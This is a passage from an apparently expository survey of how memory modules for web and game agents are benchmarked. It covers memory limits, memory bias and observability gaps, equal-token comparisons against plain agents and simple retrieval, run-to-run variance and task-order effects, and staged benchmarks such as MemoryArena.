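Failures need a control as well. An agent that buys the wrong pair may have lost the prices, or it may have had them and compared them badly. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore first check that a model can do the task when it receives every earlier result it needs. They attribute errors to missing information only under conditions where the model passes this check.

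They also ran a more direct test, in which four language models alternately stored labelled values and answered questions about them. A question could concern any of eight values, but the software showed only the latest four. When the necessary value was missing, the models were right 11.3% of the time on average. Restoring it raised accuracy to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length lowered accuracy to 0%, so the improvement came from the information itself and not from a longer prompt. In a separate lookup task, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 9.2% when they cut the visible records from sixteen to two.

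The restoration test would work for the sneakers too. The experimenter could add the missing price to the prompt in some runs and an equally long line about the shoebox in others. The effect would probably be less clear, because losing the price of the most expensive pair might not change the decision. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tasks, the first missing value likewise corresponded less closely to the first error when a model could guess the value or when it didn't affect the maximum.

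### When a gain over the baseline isn't memory

Even a clear improvement over the no-memory baseline may come from something other than remembering, because adding memory also changes other things about the agent. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) compares two kinds of agents on simulated movement tasks. Some received every measurement but had no memory, while others had a memory network but received only some of the measurements, such as positions without speeds. The agents with less information did better more often than not, so the memory network must have helped with something besides filling in the missing measurements.

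Tao and colleagues conclude that a good memory benchmark should be "memory improvable", meaning that agents that receive more information should do better than agents that receive less, with other factors roughly equal. If extra information makes no difference, either the agent wasn't missing anything important or some other problem is limiting its performance. In both cases, the task is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of memory.

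Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, offer a way to separate the two effects. They built ten games in two versions each, one that shows the player everything and one that hides part of it. They then define two differences:

memory bias = (score with memory, all visible) − (score without memory, all visible)

observability gap = (score with memory, all visible) − (score with memory, part hidden)

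Memory bias is how much the memory module raises or lowers performance when there is nothing to remember. The observability gap is the performance the agent still loses because it has to remember information instead of looking at it.

To apply this to the sneakers, an experimenter could build a second version of the shop with a sidebar that always shows the price of every pair the agent has opened. Here are some invented success rates:

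| Agent | Sidebar | No sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Without a store | 70% | 40% |
| With a store | 75% | 60% |

The usual comparison looks only at the right-hand column and credits the store with 20 points. But the store also adds 5 points when the prices are always visible, so its memory bias is 5. The observability gap is 75 − 60 = 15. It follows from the definitions that

gain over the baseline = (70 − 40) + 5 − 15 = 20

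where the first bracket is the amount that a storeless agent loses when the prices disappear. Some of the 20 points may therefore have nothing to do with remembering prices. The exact share is uncertain, because the module's side effects needn't be the same size in both shops.

Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of memory network and found that their memory bias differed, so ranking them only by their scores on the hidden versions would be unreliable. In two of the games, larger networks tended to have a worse bias but a smaller gap.

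### Ways to limit a language-model agent

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, K is part of the agent's design. But a language model usually has a context window much larger than a short shopping task requires. Five page visits come to about 36,000 tokens at the median of 7,261 per visit given earlier, and some models from 2025 could take in a million. To limit memory, the experimenter therefore has to make the software withhold part of the history, and there are several ways to do that.

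| Limit | What the model loses | What it can still see, besides the request and current page |
|---|---|---|
| Last N steps | Older pages, thoughts and actions | Recent steps and anything retrieved from a store |
| Last N page views | Older pages | All earlier thoughts and actions |
| Token cap | History that doesn't fit | A selection or summary of the history |
| Cap on stored entries | Notes beyond the cap | The remaining notes and any history still in the window |

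A limit of N steps is the closest to K. Mehrotra and colleagues use a strict version, in which the software clears the model's context at every step and supplies only the latest results. An ordinary web agent also writes thoughts, and it could copy "cheapest so far: first pair, 74 dollars" from each thought into the next, keeping the note at most one step old. This gives the agent a form of memory even with no store and a window of two steps. Cherepanov and colleagues mention a comparable agent that learned to keep track of time through patterns in its own actions. To get a true no-memory baseline, the experimenter has to remove the earlier thoughts or check that they contain no notes.

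A limit on page views leaves all those thoughts in place. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for programming agents, where tool output makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. At step t, the software replaces the output of step i with a short placeholder if i < t − M, with M = 10. The agent keeps its instructions and everything it has written. The WebVoyager agent from He and colleagues works similarly, with a limit of three page views. If the sneaker-buying agent wrote down the first price at step 3, it can still read it at step 14 under this kind of limit. A reported "window of five" could therefore mean two different experiments, depending on whether the limit also covers the agent's thoughts.

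Lindenbauer and colleagues compare this with summarising. Once 31 turns have built up, a language model condenses the oldest 21 into a summary and keeps the last ten in full. An old price may survive in the summary, so what the agent remembers depends on how well the model summarises.

A token cap limits the amount of text instead of its age. *When Does Overlap Help?* (2026) lets the memory system return any set of past steps whose total length is at most B tokens, where step i has length c_i. This allows a fair comparison between systems that keep a few long notes and systems that keep many short ones. But the paper's tests on recorded runs count every step as between 5 and 40 tokens. With B = 5,000, a system could return at least 125 such steps, but not a single web page of median length. On websites, a cap of that size mostly tests how well an agent shortens pages into notes.

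The last option is to cap the number of stored entries. In Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, a language model plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game that takes hundreds of decisions. For each decision, the software writes a fresh prompt from five labelled parts: general instructions, the format for the current situation, game rules, summaries of past runs and strategy guides. It doesn't add a transcript of earlier decisions. If it retrieves at most k_i items of size s_i from part i, the length of the prompt is of the order of

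|system prompt| + |running summary| + Σ k_i s_i

which doesn't grow as the game goes on. Cheng and colleagues can also switch off one part at a time. The agent won three of ten games without any stored material and six of ten with the strategy guides. Adding summaries of past runs left it at six. With so few games the improvement could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.37), so the study is more useful as a design for experiments than as evidence about strategy guides.

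A cap on memory entries does little if the agent still has its raw history, because it can reread the old pages. A cap also tests the rule for deleting entries. In one task, Mehrotra and colleagues gave a store room for all sixteen results that the model might need. A store that deleted the least recently used results scored 41.0%, while one that kept the latest sixteen scored 93.4%. When they restored the results that the first store had deleted, its score also rose to 93.4%. A low score under a cap can therefore mean that the store kept the wrong entries, even though it had enough room.

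These limits all leave the request and the current page intact, which is sensible because an agent that can't see its request will fail for reasons that have little to do with memory. But websites also keep records. A shopping cart shows what the agent has added, a half-finished form shows what it has entered, and some shops display recently viewed products with their prices. Such a display would show the agent all three sneaker prices again at step 14, whatever the memory limit.

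### From mazes to websites

The algorithm starts with a complete list of what the agent has to recall and when. The designer of a maze can write this list, but nobody has one for a website, because a recorded run shows what the agent did and not what it relied on. Zhao (2026) notes in *GRADE* that reliable labels of this kind don't exist at scale for any collection of agent runs.

Zhao estimates the dependencies by linking steps that use the same resource. In runs from AgentRewardBench, the collection of web-agent runs mentioned earlier, the median link spans two steps, and only 2% of links span ten or more. In tau-bench, where agents handle customer requests using a database, the median is 14.5 steps and 76% of links span at least ten. (These spans are one less than ξ, because they don't count the current step.)

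The linking rules account for some of the difference between web runs and tau-bench, so the difference doesn't show that web tasks need very little memory. For web runs, Zhao links each visit to the most recent earlier visit to the same resource, which measures how soon agents return to it. If an agent reads a price on one page and uses it on another, as in the sneaker example, the rule may not link the two steps. For tau-bench, Zhao links every important change to all earlier database lookups, including any the agent never used. Zhao therefore presents the spans as a description of the links, not as proof of how far back the agents relied on earlier information.

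On a website, the distance between seeing information and using it also depends on the agent's route. The corridor in a T-shaped maze sets the same minimum distance for every agent, but one shopping agent might open the cheapest pair first and another might open it just before paying. The same price can also appear on the results page, the product page and the cart, and the distance shortens each time the agent sees it again. *TIDE* (2026) handles this in simulated household tasks by measuring from the last time the agent saw an object to the time it used it. This distance can be measured only after the run is over, and an agent with a tighter memory limit may take a different route.

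Even a complete list of distances would often give an impractical threshold. Several of the environments that Cherepanov and colleagues analyse have a minimum distance of 2, including one with distances up to 2,055, so the theorem requires K = 1 for them. Web tasks probably have the same problem, because an agent often needs to know what it has just done. With K = 1 it would see only the current page, and it might click the same button repeatedly and run out of steps before it had any prices to compare.

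A practical experiment on a website therefore has to give up the theorem's guarantee. The experimenter can choose the facts that matter, such as the three prices, and make the window shorter than their distances but long enough for ordinary navigation. The no-memory baseline gets the same window, so both agents have the same help from recent steps. The difference between the agents is still informative if the experimenter checks for memory bias and for notes the baseline carries forward in its thoughts.

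Unlike a maze agent, a language model can also sometimes use what it learned in training to make a reasonable guess at a lost price. Mehrotra and colleagues avoid this by using arbitrary values, and they acknowledge that their tasks leave out some of the prior knowledge that helps in realistic tasks.

It is also unclear how often agents fail realistic tasks because of memory. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated the peak memory demand of 3,592 runs by a programming agent. Runs with higher demand failed more often, but the association was no longer statistically significant after controlling for run length and task difficulty. The estimates reflect the information the agent used, which may be more than a correct solution needs. If web tasks are similar, a limit that makes an agent fail shows that the agent needed memory under that limit, but its failures without the limit may have other causes.

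## The case for comparing at equal cost with simple systems

Even if a memory module helps an agent that works under a tight memory limit, a developer who pays for the module's tokens will want to know whether the agent could have done as well by using them to look at a few more products.

Researchers who prefer equal-cost comparisons treat a memory module as one of several ways to spend a budget, and count it as a success only if it beats the simplest alternative. For a web agent, that alternative is usually to take more steps. For an agent with a long record of past tasks or conversations, it is to search the raw record or put all of it in the prompt.

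### Ten steps with memory, fifteen without

The most direct test on web tasks comes from Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* Most of them were at ServiceNow, the company whose software WorkArena uses. They tested three modules that build up cross-task memory while the agent works through a benchmark:

- Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes short workflows in plain language, based on runs that a language model has judged successful.
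- Agent Skill Induction (ASI) writes small Python functions that each carry out a series of clicks and entries, and tries them out before saving them.
- ReasoningBank writes a few short lessons from every run, successful or not, and retrieves the ones most similar to the new task.

Each agent with a module could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent, which had no module, could take up to 15. The plain agent also read a shorter version of each page, because a fixed rule removed repeated text from the accessibility tree, such as a label with the same words as the button around it.

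The 15-step limit matches the token budgets only approximately. Agents choose their actions as they go, so nobody knows in advance how many tokens a task will use, and the three modules use different amounts. Hajimiri and colleagues therefore adjusted the step limit and counted every token the agents and modules used. They ran each combination three times on 655 WebArena tasks from the shop, its management system, the forum and the code-sharing site. The table gives success rates, with the average tokens per task in brackets.

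| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (73,600) | 32.7% (90,200) | 42.1% (95,500) |
| AWM, 10 steps | 39.3% (99,300) | 27.0% (88,500) | 38.0% (115,000) |
| ASI, 10 steps | 41.0% (107,300) | 29.0% (99,800) | 40.2% (125,800) |
| ReasoningBank, 10 steps | 39.3% (82,600) | 24.6% (81,000) | 37.0% (101,900) |

The plain agent had the highest average with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed about 25 more tasks than ASI and used 31% fewer tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, it used 11% more tokens than ReasoningBank and slightly more than AWM, so some of its lead there may come from the extra tokens.

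AWM did best on the forum, where it tied with the plain agent at 47.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. Hajimiri and colleagues varied the plain agent's step limit on these tasks. At ten steps, it was 0.3 points behind AWM, or about a third of a task out of 106, and AWM was already using about a quarter more tokens. The plain agent matched AWM at 15 steps and beat it at higher limits. It stopped improving at around 25 steps, and up to that point it still used fewer tokens than AWM.

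On WorkArena, the results were closer. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both completed 55.6% of the tasks, but ReasoningBank used about 10% more tokens. AWM completed 53.5% and was the cheapest of the four. With only 99 attempts per agent, a two-point difference is too small to mean much.

An obvious objection is that the plain agent had two advantages, more steps and shorter pages. Hajimiri and colleagues separated them with Gemini 3 Flash. Weighting their figures by the number of tasks on each site gives these averages:

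| Plain agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, full pages | 41.4% | 72,700 |
| 10 steps, shortened pages | 42.6% | 63,900 |
| 15 steps, full pages | 45.4% | 82,700 |
| 15 steps, shortened pages | 44.8% | 73,600 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra steps, while the shorter pages mainly saved tokens. The top row is the most surprising because the plain agent, with the same ten steps and full pages, already did slightly better than ASI and two points better than AWM and ReasoningBank. On average, then, the modules did worse than a no-memory baseline even in the ordinary comparison.

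Hajimiri and colleagues also shortened the pages for the memory agents, testing two models on the shop. This raised some success rates and lowered others, but didn't close the gap. ASI came closest, with 45.8% against the plain agent's 46.0%, but used 30% more tokens. The researchers also raised the step limits to 15 for agents with memory and 20 for those without, for one model on three sites. ASI moved ahead by 0.2 points on the management system, but over all three sites the plain agent still led, 48.6% to 47.4%, and used 27% fewer tokens.

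The comparison with ReasoningBank is weaker than those with AWM and ASI. AWM, ASI and the plain agent ran on the same code with almost the same prompts. ReasoningBank ran on its own code, with different prompts and more randomness in the model's choice of words, so the difference in scores may not be due to memory alone.

### Why the modules did badly

Part of the answer is that the agent rereads the stored workflows in its prompt at every step. On the shop with Gemini 3 Flash, AWM used 22,800 more tokens per task than the plain agent with ten steps and full pages. Only 6,300 of those went to writing and managing the workflows. The agent itself used the other 16,500, so a cheaper model for writing the workflows would save little. The full 22,800 tokens would be enough for about three more page visits, at the median of 7,261 tokens per visit given earlier.

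Raising the plain agent's step limit by half, from 10 to 15, increased its token use on the shop by only 12.5%, because a higher limit makes no difference to tasks that finish early.

The modules also stored bad advice. AWM and ReasoningBank use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded. On the shop with Gemini 3 Flash, 49.5% of AWM's workflows came from runs that had failed. For ReasoningBank, 52.9% of the runs it labelled as successes were failures, so it stored lessons from them as good advice. On the forum, where AWM did best, only 10.9% of its workflows came from failed runs.

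ASI tests new functions before adding them to its library, but a function that fails can still pass the test if the agent then completes the task with ordinary clicks. One saved function fills in every refund request with the complaint that the product broke after three days.

These problems limit what the study can show about memory in general. A more accurate judge might have produced more useful memory stores. Hajimiri and colleagues also acknowledge that tasks in WebArena and WorkArena are largely self-contained, so an agent rarely needs information from earlier tasks. They describe the plain agent as acting only on the current page, so its results fit the earlier suspicion that an agent can complete many WebArena tasks one page at a time.

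### Deciding what counts as equal

Hajimiri and colleagues gave the plain agent a larger budget. An experimenter can also cut the memory agent's budget, which may give a very different result. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) did this with agents that operate phone apps. Mobile-Agent-E, which uses about 56,400 tokens per step, went from completing 10.2% of tasks within three attempts to completing none. This shows that the agent can't work on a small budget, but it is weak evidence about the agent's memory, because planning and other components shared the reduced budget. For M3A, which uses fewer tokens, the benchmark's ratio for rating memory rose from 0.41 to 0.96 under the token limit. *MemGUI-Bench* interprets this as a sign that memory becomes relatively more valuable when tokens are scarce.

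Some developers of memory systems now compare them at equal token budgets. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares its own method with three versions of ReasoningBank, giving each of the four systems 6 million tokens for running tasks. This is fairer than ignoring token use, but all four systems have memory, so the comparison can only show which module uses the tokens best. It would also need a plain agent with the same 6 million tokens to show whether any of the modules is a good use of them.

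It is harder to match costs when an agent builds its memory in advance. Suppose that building the store takes B tokens, that the agent then uses it for N tasks, and that reading from it adds r tokens to each task. The cost of memory per task is

B / N + r

For example, an agent might use 60,000 tokens learning how a shoe shop arranges its pages. If its notes then add 1,000 tokens to each purchase but save 4,000 tokens of navigation, the agent recovers the initial 60,000 tokens after 60,000 / (4,000 − 1,000) = 20 purchases. In a benchmark with ten purchases, the notes would look wasteful. Hajimiri and colleagues restrict their conclusion to modules that keep learning during the tasks, because those modules keep using tokens to build their memory.

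*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) provides a strong counterexample. It describes a memory system that IBM has put into its products and reports tests on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as shopping, email and payments, rather than browsing web pages. The system extracted short lessons from practice tasks and merged those with the same meaning. The agent then read the lessons during 168 test tasks.

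With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding all 191 lessons raised the share of completed tasks from 79.8% to 89.3% but used 78% more tokens per task. With the weaker gpt-oss-120b, giving the agent about 29 selected lessons per task raised the share from 39.9% to 55.4%, while token use rose only from 110,000 to 116,000. A plain agent seems very unlikely to gain 15 points from 6,000 extra tokens.

The 55.4% probably makes the memory look a little better than it is, because Jayaram and colleagues tried four set-ups on the same test tasks and this was the best. Their token counts also appear to leave out the practice tasks. Supplying every lesson, a rule they fixed in advance, gave 51.2% for 166,000 tokens. Even so, this is good evidence that a memory module can be worth the tokens it uses when the same mistakes recur. Most of the failures they saw were recurring mistakes, such as reading only the first page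 of a long list.

They also nearly published a misleading comparison. With DeepSeek-V3.2, their agent scored 89.3% and an agent with a rival memory system, ACE, scored 80.4%. But without any memory the two agents scored 79.8% and 72.0%, because ACE's agent used a different prompt and different worked examples. Memory added 9.5 points to their agent's score and 8.4 to that of ACE's agent, so almost all of the nine-point lead came from the agents themselves. Matching token use would not have revealed this, although ACE did use far more tokens, 634,000 per task against 263,000.

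### Searching the raw record

A developer who already has a log of past conversations or tasks can let the agent search it directly, without paying for a model to turn it into notes first. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its simplest form, software splits the log into chunks, finds those most relevant to the current question, and puts them in the prompt unchanged.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, use simple retrieval as the reference for judging memory systems. They began with questions about long chat histories. Their definitions, applied to a set of questions, come to this:

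memory benefit = share of questions that only the memory system answers correctly

memory tax = share of questions that only simple retrieval answers correctly

net value = memory benefit − memory tax

The net value equals the difference between the two systems' accuracies, because the questions that both get right cancel out. A small net value can hide large differences in which questions each system gets right. On PersonaMem-v2, a set of questions about users' preferences, a system called MemoryOS answered 48.2% correctly with Qwen3.6-27B and one round of simple retrieval answered 46.8%, so the net value was 1.4 points. But the tax, the share of questions that only retrieval answered correctly, was 17.1 points. The benefit, the share that only MemoryOS answered correctly, must therefore have been 18.5 points.

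When a memory system does worse than simple retrieval, the reason is often that a model dropped details when it rewrote the record. In one chat, a user mentioned that 500 points at a grocery shop were worth a $5 discount. One memory system saved a note about the points offer without the amount, and later gave the discount as $1. Simple retrieval found the original sentence and answered correctly.

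Such losses were common. He, Zhoubian and colleagues tested eleven memory systems on three sets of questions with three models, and let each system read at least as large a share of its store as simple retrieval read of the raw log. Only 9 of the 99 resulting scores were higher than retrieval's with a second round of searching. None of the nine was on LongMemEval-s, where most answers are stated somewhere in the chat and the agent only has to find them.

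They then tested memory from past tasks, using Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The agent gathered experience on training tasks to use on new ones. Simple retrieval gave it the full records of the two most similar past tasks. The table shows success rates for the household tasks in ALFWorld and scores out of 100 for WebShop, with average tokens per task in brackets. These averages include a share of the tokens used to build the memory store.

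| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2% (75,900) | 45.9 (9,400) |
| Simple retrieval | 73.1% (234,800) | 38.4 (36,800) |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7% (254,000) | 34.3 (40,100) |
| Memp (workflows) | 76.1% (237,700) | 44.5 (37,600) |
| G-Memory (insights and past runs) | 73.9% (259,600) | 39.5 (65,100) |
| SkillPro (skills) | 47.0% (1,226,300) | 42.5 (297,700) |

In ALFWorld, every kind of memory except SkillPro helped, in some cases by more than 20 points. In WebShop, every kind lowered the score. Simple retrieval nearly quadrupled the cost, and the others at least quadrupled it. The agent also took more steps in WebShop with memory than without. Perhaps a model this small had trouble ignoring the records of other purchases, but the results don't establish this.

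In the WebShop column, whether Memp appears to help also depends on the baseline. Memp scored 6.1 points higher than simple retrieval, which is its net value by the paper's definition, but 1.4 points lower than using no memory at all. A researcher who reported only the comparison with retrieval could present Memp as a success on a benchmark where the best policy was to remember nothing from earlier tasks. WebShop scores include partial credit for products that only partly match the request.

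The differences were smaller on Mind2Web, which was used here to test single steps along recorded routes through real websites. Scores were 49.9% with ReasoningBank, 48.5% without memory and 45.3% with simple retrieval.

The large gains in ALFWorld may come partly from using more tokens. Memp shortened the average run from 32 steps to 23 but used three times as many tokens as the agent without memory. *Memory Tax* doesn't test an agent without memory at three times the token budget, so it's unclear how much of the 24-point gain would remain in that comparison. An agent that has failed a household task at the 50-step limit might keep opening the same cupboards if given another 50 steps, or it might complete the task.

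Another simple competitor is an agent that receives its entire history. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, propose measuring the difference, which they call the context saturation gap:

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history in the prompt

The two agents must use the same model and the same scoring. If Δ is large and positive, the memory system has an advantage over giving the model everything. If Δ is close to zero or negative, the record may be short enough for the model to read in full, in which case the benchmark is a poor place to demonstrate better recall. Jiang and colleagues add that Δ shouldn't serve as a pass mark, because a memory system may be useful for other reasons, such as speed or ease of updating.

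*Memory Tax* covers conversations and documents, not web tasks, but its scores show how the measure behaves. On LongMemEval-s, Qwen3.6-27B answered 68.4% of the questions when it had the full chat history. With the memory system A-MEM it answered 79.4%, a gap (Δ) of 11.0 points. Simple retrieval with two rounds reached 81.4%, a gap of 13.0. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna, A-MEM's gap fell to zero, while retrieval still had a gap of 6.0. A positive gap therefore shows that selecting from a long history helps, but the selecting may not require a memory system.

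The gap also leaves out time and token use, which can favour either side. A model given the full history has to process all of it for every question, but nobody has to build a memory store first. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a model with the full history answered in 1.7 seconds, while MemoryOS took 32 seconds. Another system, Nemori, answered in 1.1 seconds but had used about 7 million tokens to build its store.

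### Why one run can mislead

Many of the differences in these studies are a few percentage points, and the same web agent's score can vary by that much between runs. The model may generate different text, or a page may load too slowly. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) ran a plain GPT-5-mini agent three times on all 812 WebArena tasks. It completed 65.4% of them at least once but only 43.3% all three times, so it completed about 22% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

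On the code-sharing site, the agent completed 33 of the 180 tasks in some runs and failed them in others. If each of these had an even chance of success in any run, the number completed would have a standard deviation of roughly √33 / 2, or about 2.9 tasks. That is 1.6 percentage points, reasonably close to the 2.0 that Ye and colleagues observed. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than two points roughly a third of the time.

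In Hajimiri and colleagues' results on the shop with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent scored 47.6%, 49.7% and 46.0% in its three runs, and ReasoningBank scored 44.4%, 44.9% and 47.1%. Someone who ran each agent once could have found memory ahead by one point or behind by more than five.

Cross-task memory adds another source of variation. The calculation above treats the tasks as independent, which is reasonable for a plain agent because a failure affects only one task. An agent with a store may save a bad lesson after a failure and use it in many later tasks, which then succeed or fail together. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which a map website didn't load properly and the agent estimated a driving distance with a formula for the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The answer happened to be acceptable, so the agent saved the method and used it on later map tasks instead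 of the site's route planner. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it reused it.

Ye and colleagues compared the plain agent with AWM and ReasoningBank on WebArena and two other benchmarks. Memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On the code-sharing site, the difference between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. But a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and the pattern weakened with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the variation on only 5 of 12 measures. These results are better evidence that scores vary a great deal with or without memory than that memory always makes them less stable.

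ReasoningBank raised the average WebArena score over three runs from 54.8% to 56.3%. The p-value was 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments if memory had no effect. With six runs per agent, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. This is still weak evidence that memory helps, although a small benefit is quite possible.

The order of the tasks made a larger difference. Ye and colleagues found that WebArena's default order tends to run from easy to hard, so an agent can fill its store with lessons from early successes before it reaches the difficult tasks. They shuffled the tasks in two ways and ran everything three more times for each.

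| Order of tasks | Plain agent | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The plain agent has the same score in every row because it carries nothing from one task to the next, so it needed no new runs. On the shuffled tasks, both memory modules scored four to six points lower than the plain agent. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled rows are probably closer to the results a customer would get.

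The size of this effect also varies. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks require the agent to understand images, ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling. On WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 51.0% in the default order and 48.0% in a shuffled one, compared with 49.0% for the plain agent. Ye and colleagues suspect that vague instructions cause part of the loss from shuffling, because the model that writes the lessons isn't told what the agent can do. For example, it kept recommending programming interfaces to an agent that could only use a browser. They recovered 31% of the loss by giving clearer instructions and more feedback, but they don't know what caused the rest.

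These findings somewhat strengthen the case against the modules in Hajimiri and colleagues' study. The agents in that study also worked through the tasks in sequence, and the default order, if they used it, should have helped the modules. Even when Ye and colleagues removed the problem of the unreliable judge by telling the modules whether each task had really succeeded, they found little benefit on average. In Hajimiri and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash, the modules used 14% to 48% more tokens than the plain agent with ten steps and full pages, whereas Ye and colleagues expected the additional cost of memory to be minimal.

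Papers still compare systems on tasks in the default order. *EvoWeave* (2026) tests several memory systems on WebArena's tasks in the order they were released, starting each system with an empty memory. All the systems face the same order, so comparing them with each other is reasonable. The agent without memory may be at a disadvantage, because only the others can benefit from an easy start. *EvoWeave* reports how many tokens each system used but doesn't equalise token use.

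### Worth buying, or in use

Someone who favours memory limits can accept all these results and reply that they concern a different question. An equal-cost comparison shows whether a module is worth its cost, but not whether the agent used what it remembered.

Hajimiri and colleagues counted how often agents referred to ReasoningBank's lessons while they worked and found 8 to 12 mentions per task. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent mentioned at least one lesson in over 95% of tasks, so it clearly used its memory, but it still did worse than the plain agent. In one task, it had to name the five best-selling products of 2023. A stored lesson about handling ties drew its attention to tie-breaking, and it got the fourth and fifth products wrong. The plain agent read the same report and listed all five correctly.

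An equal-cost comparison can also miss what memory contributes. An agent that noted the price of the first pair of sneakers and one that reopened the page to check it may both buy the right pair using the same number of tokens. The comparison is then a tie, even though the first agent depended on its memory. That doesn't matter to a developer choosing between the agents, but it does to a researcher who wants to know what the memory contributed.

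The results for ASI on WebArena's shop-management system fit both views. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of ten steps, ASI completed 52.8% of these tasks and the plain agent with full pages completed 48.7%, so the stored functions appear to have helped. But the plain agent with 15 steps and shortened pages completed 55.7% and used 29% fewer tokens than ASI, so the functions were not worth the extra tokens.

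Even the four-point gain may have little to do with remembering. The stored functions averaged about 2.4 actions each, so if calling one counts as a single step, ASI could fit more actions into its ten steps than the plain agent could. Limiting individual clicks and entries instead of steps would help separate that advantage from the value of what the agent had learned.

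## The case for building tasks that cannot be done without memory

The plain agent in Hajimiri and colleagues' study did well partly because most WebArena tasks are self-contained, so even an excellent memory module can add little. Some researchers conclude that benchmarks should use different tasks.

Memory limits don't solve this problem either. If the first search result is an acceptable pair of sneakers, an agent can buy it whether its context window holds one step or fifty, so its score doesn't depend on what it remembers. A tight limit can also cause failures that customers would never see, because the agent sold to them would still have the missing page in its context window. On this view, it is better to test the agent as people will use it, on tasks where something it learns early determines what it should do later. Huang and colleagues want benchmark results to reflect the memory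 mechanism rather than "short-horizon prompting or incidental heuristics". Among other things, they suggest testing whether an agent can resume a task after a long gap.

On a benchmark that requires memory, an agent should fail without the earlier information and be able to succeed with it. Most of the benchmarks below aim for the first condition, but only one tests every task for both.

### Purchases and searches in stages

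*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks that an agent completes in stages. Each stage is a separate session, and when it ends, the agent keeps only what its memory system can retrieve later.

In the 150 shopping tasks, which use WebShop's products, the agent buys six related items in a fixed order. One task starts with a facial cleanser, then a toner. The instructions for the toner include compatibility rules, such as that a gel cleanser goes with an astringent toner but not a milky or rose one. But the agent has to remember which cleanser it bought. Each later stage offers five candidates, three compatible with the earlier purchases and two incompatible. A preference, such as the highest rating or the lowest price, then singles out one of the three.

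The 221 search tasks come from BrowseComp-Plus. To build them, He, Wang and colleagues gave each of its 830 questions to a model with search tools and removed the ones it could answer in a single interaction. They split each remaining question into a series of smaller queries that each add one condition, and human annotators checked that the agent could answer each query from what came before. A task has between 2 and 16 queries, and only the last answer counts towards the success rate.

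He, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of carrying information between stages. Some agents received the full history. Others used one of five memory systems, including Letta, Mem0 and ReasoningBank, which condense the history. The rest used one of four retrieval systems to search the history. All the memory and retrieval systems worked with GPT-5-mini. The table shows ten of the thirteen set-ups.

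| Source of earlier information | Shopping: all six items right | Shopping: average share of items right | Search: final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GPT-5-mini | 1% | 58% | 6% |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 76% | 7% |
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 79% | 2% |
| Letta | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 45% | 24% |
| ReasoningBank | 0% | 27% | 10% |
| Keyword retrieval (BM25) | 0% | 56% | 28% |
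| Retrieval by similar meaning | 0% | 55% | 23% |
| MemoRAG | 0% | 54% | 22% |
| GraphRAG | 0% | 52% | 4% |

On shopping tasks, no memory or retrieval system did as well as giving GPT-5-mini the full history. On search tasks, where the record averages 122,400 tokens per task, most of these systems did much better than the full history, and plain keyword retrieval did best.

Some of the shopping failures are clearly failures of memory. In one task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar and then needed a wall mount for a television. Under the rules, compact soundbars don't go with low-profile mounts. Keyword retrieval returned the rules but not the earlier purchase, and the agent bought a low-profile mount.

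But forgetting can't explain most of the low scores. Consider a rule that ignores compatibility and buys whichever of the five candidates has the best rating or price, as the preference requires. It gets the first item right, because nothing comes before it. After that, it is right whenever the best of the five is one of the three compatible products. If the incompatible products are no better or worse on average, and there are no ties, this happens three times in five. The expected results are

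average share of items right = (1 + 5 × 3/5) / 6 ≈ 67%

all six items right = (3/5)⁵ ≈ 8%

He, Wang and colleagues didn't run this rule, and it assumes that the program reads every price and rating correctly. Still, the rule would beat every system in the table that used GPT-5-mini, without using any memory. GPT-5-mini must often have chosen badly among the candidates it saw. In one recorded run, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it opened, for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found one for $13.45.

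A slightly cleverer rule might do even better. If three of the toners are astringents and the other two are milky or rose, an agent could guess from the list alone which kind is compatible.

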